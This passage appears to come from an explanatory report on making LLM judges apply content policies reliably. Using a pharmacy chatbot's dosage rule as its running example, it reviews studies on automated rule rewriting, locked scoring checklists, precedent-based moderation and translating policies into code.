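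*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a model estimates how much of what users see violates each policy. If one view in 1,000 is a violation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. The researchers say most of their false alarms concern borderline content rather than plainly harmless content. They also warn that test sets assembled for convenience can misstate error rates, because mistakes may be more common in the content that users see most.

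Pinterest's practice is the closest thing to evidence on whether testing before launch helps. A model and its prompt must first perform well enough on cases labelled by specialists, and the company keeps checking random samples after launch. The system has run daily for over a year, and Dobi and colleagues report that its decisions are comparable in quality to human review. This is consistent with the launch test being useful, but it doesn't show how closely the test score matched later errors. Pinterest also has policy specialists and a stream of real content to draw on, which a shop launching its first chatbot does not.

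*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) distinguishes tests before launch, which catch known failures, from monitoring, which catches new ones. For the pharmacy, monitoring would mean having a pharmacist read a random sample of conversations, including those in which the judge allowed the answer. At 50 conversations a week, ruling out an error rate above 1% would take six weeks without an error, and the count would have to restart whenever the rule or the judge changed.

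## Repairing a rule with clarifications, examples, precedents or code

The dosage rule failed its invented test mainly because of its wording. The owner could reword the rule, add examples, or replace part of it with stored decisions or computer code. These repairs change different things, and some take far more work than others.

| Repair | What changes | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The rule's wording | An author who checks the new meaning, and a fresh test |
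| Fixed checklist | How the judge divides the rule into smaller questions | One round of drafting and review; for scores, about 200 cases that people have graded |
| Examples | What the judge reads besides the rule | Some labelled cases |
| Precedents | The verdict becomes a vote among similar past cases | Thousands of labelled cases |
| Code | Software applies some or all of the rule | Technical staff, and an expert to check the translation |
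| Ready-made policy | Someone else writes the first version | No fee in some cases, but time to adapt and test it |

### Letting a model rewrite the rule

He and colleagues automated the clarification of the rules they had adapted from Claude's constitution. A single Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judged the same conversations under each of their 12 methods of interpretation. The researchers then picked the five rules on which the 12 verdicts had the highest average entropy.

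For each rule, they then collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means that the 12 readings split 8 to 4 or more evenly. A smaller Qwen model proposed new wordings. In the simpler version of the method, this model received the rule and three of these conversations and wrote ten rewrites of the rule. The program kept the rewrite with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until it had run ten rounds or the improvement fell below 0.01.

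In the other version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with a reward:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − share of the text changed)

The second part is meant to keep the new rule close to the old one, but it is weak. On the difficult conversations, an unchanged rule scores at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, while a rewrite that shares nothing with the original but produces perfect agreement scores 0.80.

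The table shortens the best rewrites and gives their average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers kept out of the rewriting.

| The response must originally... | After the rewrite, it must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
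| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but they come from 12 readings by one model. None of these rules was among the five that the researchers' panel of different models had disagreed on most. The panel had already agreed on the torture rule in 76% of conversations, one of its highest rates. A deployer who wants a rule to work the same way with another judge would have to test it on that judge.

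### Does the new wording keep the old meaning?

A pasta recipe doesn't discourage or oppose torture, so it violates the original torture rule if the judge reads the rule literally, but complies if the judge considers the rule's purpose. The recipe doesn't promote torture either, so it satisfies the new rule on any reading. The rewrite removed the disagreement by replacing a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it, which almost every conversation satisfies. Many rule writers would be happy with that, but one who wanted the chatbot to object when a user praises torture would have lost that requirement. The change is easy to overlook, and the paper's discussion mistakenly treats the weaker wording as the original.

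Seven annotators compared the old and new rules. They scored a rewrite 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, 0 if they were unsure, and −1 if it changed the meaning significantly. A majority accepted each of the five rewrites in the table, but the rewrite of the torture rule averaged only 0.43, so at least one annotator must have scored it −1.

The simpler method did much worse, failing this check on four of the five rules. It instructed the model to keep each rule's core intent but did not reward this when selecting rewrites. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Twelve readers can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, so selecting only for agreement may well favor this rule.

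The annotators could compare two texts, but they couldn't ask what the author had wanted. The pharmacy's owner can check a rewrite better by running the judge on the labelled test set. If the rewrite makes the judge block an answer that the owner wants to send, it has a problem that comparing the wordings couldn't confirm.

### Fixing one reading in advance

A judge normally interprets a rule again for every case. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a model do most of the interpretation once, by turning a marking scheme into a checklist with descriptions of each score and rules about evidence. The software then locks the checklist, so that the judge uses the same one for every text, and stores a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. For each item, the judge decides whether a feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites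 evidence that the software can check against the text. Finally, the system uses 200 texts that people have already marked to convert the judge's scores to the human scale.

On student essays, this method raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human markers from 0.46 to 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. But ordinary scoring reached 0.54 with the same conversion to the human scale, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on the checklist. Removing only the lock lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07 across four datasets, but no drop was clearly larger than the margin of error.

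A yes/no rule has no scale to convert, so the pharmacy could try a locked checklist without 200 marked cases. Hong and colleagues warn that a vague marking scheme may produce an equally vague checklist. If the model turns "a prescription" into "any prescription", locking the checklist will make the judge repeat that mistake in every conversation, so the owner should read the checklist before locking it.

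An owner could also work out from a judge's verdicts which rules it is applying. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes a method that finds the concepts behind each verdict, checks that they are enough to flip the verdict, and merges them into a short list of rules. The pharmacy's list might include "Any mention of a number of tablets is a violation", which the owner would recognise as wrong. Crossing it out wouldn't change the judge, so the owner would have to add a correction to the policy and run the cases again.

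### Examples and precedents

People who can recognise a bad answer but can't define one, like several participants in the YouTube study, may prefer to give the judge decided cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, compared several ways of doing this at Xiaohongshu, which runs the RedNote app. The systems sorted posts into four levels of risk by how much the posts stirred up hostility between men and women. New exemptions in the policy then changed the correct label for 20% of the posts. The table gives precision averaged over the four levels, and recall followed the same pattern.

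| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Similar labelled posts in the prompt, never updated | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned model with an editable library of cases | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| CaseLaw, the researchers' system | 84.6% | 82.9% |

Adding examples helped a lot. Even after the policy changed, the model did better with outdated examples than with the current policy text. However, the software picked the most similar examples from a library of 40,000, whereas the pharmacy has only 40 cases.

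Examples can also mislead. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that small models acting as agents can break a policy on a new case after seeing a correct precedent. In the pharmacy, a judge that has seen an allowed answer about prescribed sleeping tablets might allow the next answer about sleeping tablets without checking for a prescription. Extra training nearly eliminated such violations, but a shop that rents its judge usually can't retrain it. Pairs of examples that differ in one fact might help the judge identify which fact matters, although paired examples did not close the gap between Korean and English rules in Han and Kim's experiment.

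CaseLaw does not use the written rule to decide on a post. A specially trained model reduces a new post to its main claim, topic and most suspicious passages. Software then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of labeled posts and gives the new post the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, the software sends the post to a person. To change the policy, the company changes the labels in the library, not the models.

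CaseLaw's small loss after the policy change is impressive, but it depended on a lot of human work. Twenty expert moderators labelled the posts, with repeated blind checks. If the new exemptions affected the library as much as the whole collection, people had to relabel about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases under the new rule before CaseLaw could apply it. The written policy was also at a disadvantage because a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model applied it, and a leading model might have done much better.

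Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CaseLaw depends on accurate, balanced and up-to-date cases. Many near-copies of one mislabelled case, for example, could outvote the correct ones. Similarity may also be a poor guide for the pharmacy, because software that compares whole messages could rate "I have a prescription" and "I don't have a prescription" as almost the same. With only 40 cases, the pharmacy would probably find no match for most new questions and send them to a pharmacist.

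### Translating a policy into code

Code gives the same result every time it receives the same information. Most research on turning policies into code concerns access control, which determines who may view or change which records.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to translate rules about hospital records, academic conferences and university courses into a graph of people, records and permissions. The models first rewrite sentences with unclear pronouns or missing subjects, then extract each rule and add it to the graph. On the original documents, the result was exactly right for 97.3% to 99.6% of sentences, depending on the document.

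The researchers also built a program to check the finished graph. They tested the program by deliberately damaging the graph (mutation testing), for instance by deleting permissions or adding ones that no sentence supported. The program caught 915 of the 918 faults (99.7%), but the researchers had designed the faults around the program's checks.

A second set of faults imitated mistakes that language models had made. The program caught only 69 of the 183 faults (37.7%) that gave someone too much access. In the type that was hardest to catch, a permission for one item became a permission for the whole group it belongs to, such as access to a patient's full record instead of just the ID number. The program missed 109 of 120 of these because the new permission looks normal. Another check, which compared each permission with its original sentence, caught 114 of the 120. It also flagged 2% to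 5% of the correct permissions, so a person would still have to review the flags.

Habib and colleagues then tested the translation on 38 reworded sentences from the conference document. It got 16 right, compared with 19 when the same sentences had their original wording. The drop of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a drop of 21.1 to a gain of 5.3, so rewording might have had no effect or a large one.

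The 19 out of 38 result is more worrying. In the main experiment, the translation was right for 98.1% of sentences in the same document, but the rewording test used fewer models and newer versions of them. A finished translation stays the same, but repeating the process a few months later can produce a different one. The models cost about 1 to 5 cents per sentence in a clean run, but the researchers intend an expert to review the result, and that review would cost far more.

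*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that translates access rules into Rego, a programming language for policies. The system divides each sentence into parts, such as the person, the action and any conditions, then writes the code, checks it for errors and tests it. The code passed every check and test for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% when the same model received one simple request. Much of this difference arose because the simple request produced code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the success rate was 90.9% for the system and 74.0% for the simple request.

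Code can pass the tests without doing what the author wanted, because the system derives the tests from its own reading of the sentence, and the same misreading can affect both the code and the tests. Code can also run without errors and still omit part of a rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe models that drop conditions such as "for their team", which gives too many people access. With the simple request, the generated code lacked a correct ban for five of eight prohibitions.

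### Which rules can become code?

Software can apply a rule directly if it can look up, count or compare everything the rule mentions. It can apply "sell at most two packets per customer", for example, but not "sell a reasonable amount". Replacing "a reasonable amount" with "at most two packets" would turn a standard into a precise rule, with the drawbacks that Kaplow described. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which presents a tool for translating policies, acknowledges that ambiguous or context-dependent language may lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

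Many policies contain both kinds of wording. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, therefore use code to count, compare and combine, and small language models to answer narrow questions that need judgment. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the review of documents in a similar way. The pharmacy could divide its questions like this:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is this medicine on the shop's list of strong painkillers? | Code, once a pharmacist has written the list |
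| Is the patient under 12? | Code if the customer enters an age in a form, otherwise a language model |
| Does the answer tell the customer how much to take? | A language model |
| Is the advice reasonable for this patient? | A language model, or preferably a pharmacist |
| Does at least one of the rule's conditions hold? | Code, using the answers to the other questions |

SCOPE builds such a program by trial and error. It starts from a small set of cases labelled by people. Language models then invent new cases on which the program is likely to depart from the policy, a strong model labels these cases after reading the whole policy, and the system revises the program. The finished program runs on cheap models, and its verdicts varied much less between runs than those of reasoning models. But the program depends on how the strong model interprets the policy. If that model interprets it as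 accepting any prescription, the program will probably accept any prescription too.

Code can sometimes replace a language model's judgment. *ExecRubrics* (2026) reports that Python versions of written criteria often matched or beat a language model applying the criteria directly, including on healthcare answers. But the task was to tell better answers from worse ones, and the better of two answers can still be unsafe.

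### Starting from an expert's policy

A deployer can also start from a policy someone else has written. OpenAI's teen safety policies, released in March 2026, cover six topics: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped set their scope and refine the edge cases. None of the policies covers medicine doses, so the pharmacy's owner would still have to write the dosage rule.

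OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt, extend and translate them. An edited policy, however, is no longer the text that the experts reviewed. No known study measures how such edits affect a judge's accuracy.

In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) had five IBM employees, including legal, security and AI specialists, discuss and correct 102 imperfect draft policies. Each policy lists what a chatbot's reply may and may not contain. A sixth person with real authority in the company then decided which to approve. The collection shrank to 80, partly because the participants merged duplicates. The approver also rejected some policies because the risks they covered didn't need a policy in that setting. Participants mostly ignored the fields for what the software should do after a violation.

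In a second experiment, three other legal experts wrote a policy from scratch. They found the format easy to understand, but copied the file into Word to edit it. The experiments involved small groups of professionals who could consult one another. They tested how people used the format, not whether the edits led to better verdicts.

Baracaldo and colleagues also give an example of why even a well-written expert policy can't suit everyone. A tourism chatbot can discuss alcohol where adults may drink, but it must not help minors obtain it. Where the law prohibits alcohol, the chatbot must not recommend a bar to anyone. Using either policy in the other place would be a serious mistake.

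### A repair for the dosage rule

The owner's main problems are unclear wording and a rule that doesn't match what the owner wants, so clarification is the obvious repair to try first. With a pharmacist's help, the owner writes:

"Every answer that tells someone how much of a medicine to take, or how often, must meet at least one of these conditions: (1) it gives a dose from the packet list below for the patient's age, and the customer has mentioned no other medicine and no pregnancy; or (2) it repeats a dose that the customer has quoted from the patient's current prescription for that medicine. Neither condition covers missed doses. The patient is the person who will take the medicine."

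| Problem with the old rule | What changed | Verdict under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| It blocked the dose on an ibuprofen packet | Condition 1 allows packet doses | Allowed |
| A prescription for antibiotics might have covered sleeping tablets | The prescription must be for "that medicine" | Violation |
| A mother asked about her son's medicine, but the prescription was his | "The patient" replaces "the customer" | Allowed if the answer repeats the dose she quoted |
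| It let the chatbot tell a customer on a blood thinner to double a dose after missing one | Neither condition covers missed doses | Violation |
| The judge couldn't know whether a pharmacist had approved an answer | The owner removed this exception | Depends on the other conditions |

The judge can't see the shop's packets, so the owner has to add the packet doses for common medicines to the policy and keep them up to date. If the shop had a programmer, code could look up the doses instead. The rule no longer applies to "take it with food", because that advice doesn't say how much to take or how often. A chatbot that only tells a customer to ask the pharmacist about a missed tablet doesn't violate the rule either.

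Some problems remain. It's unclear whether a prescription that ran out yesterday is "current". A customer who writes "my doctor said two a day" hasn't quoted the prescription, so a literal judge will block an answer the owner might want to send. The judge may still overlook the word "don't" when a customer has no prescription.

This repair changes the rule's meaning on purpose, so before running the judge, the owner writes down which of the 40 old verdicts should change. Suppose the owner expects 9 changes and gets 11, including all 9. The two unexpected changes could be random, so the owner reruns the judge on those cases and then reads both conversations. The new rule must also pass a test on fresh cases before the owner switches it on.
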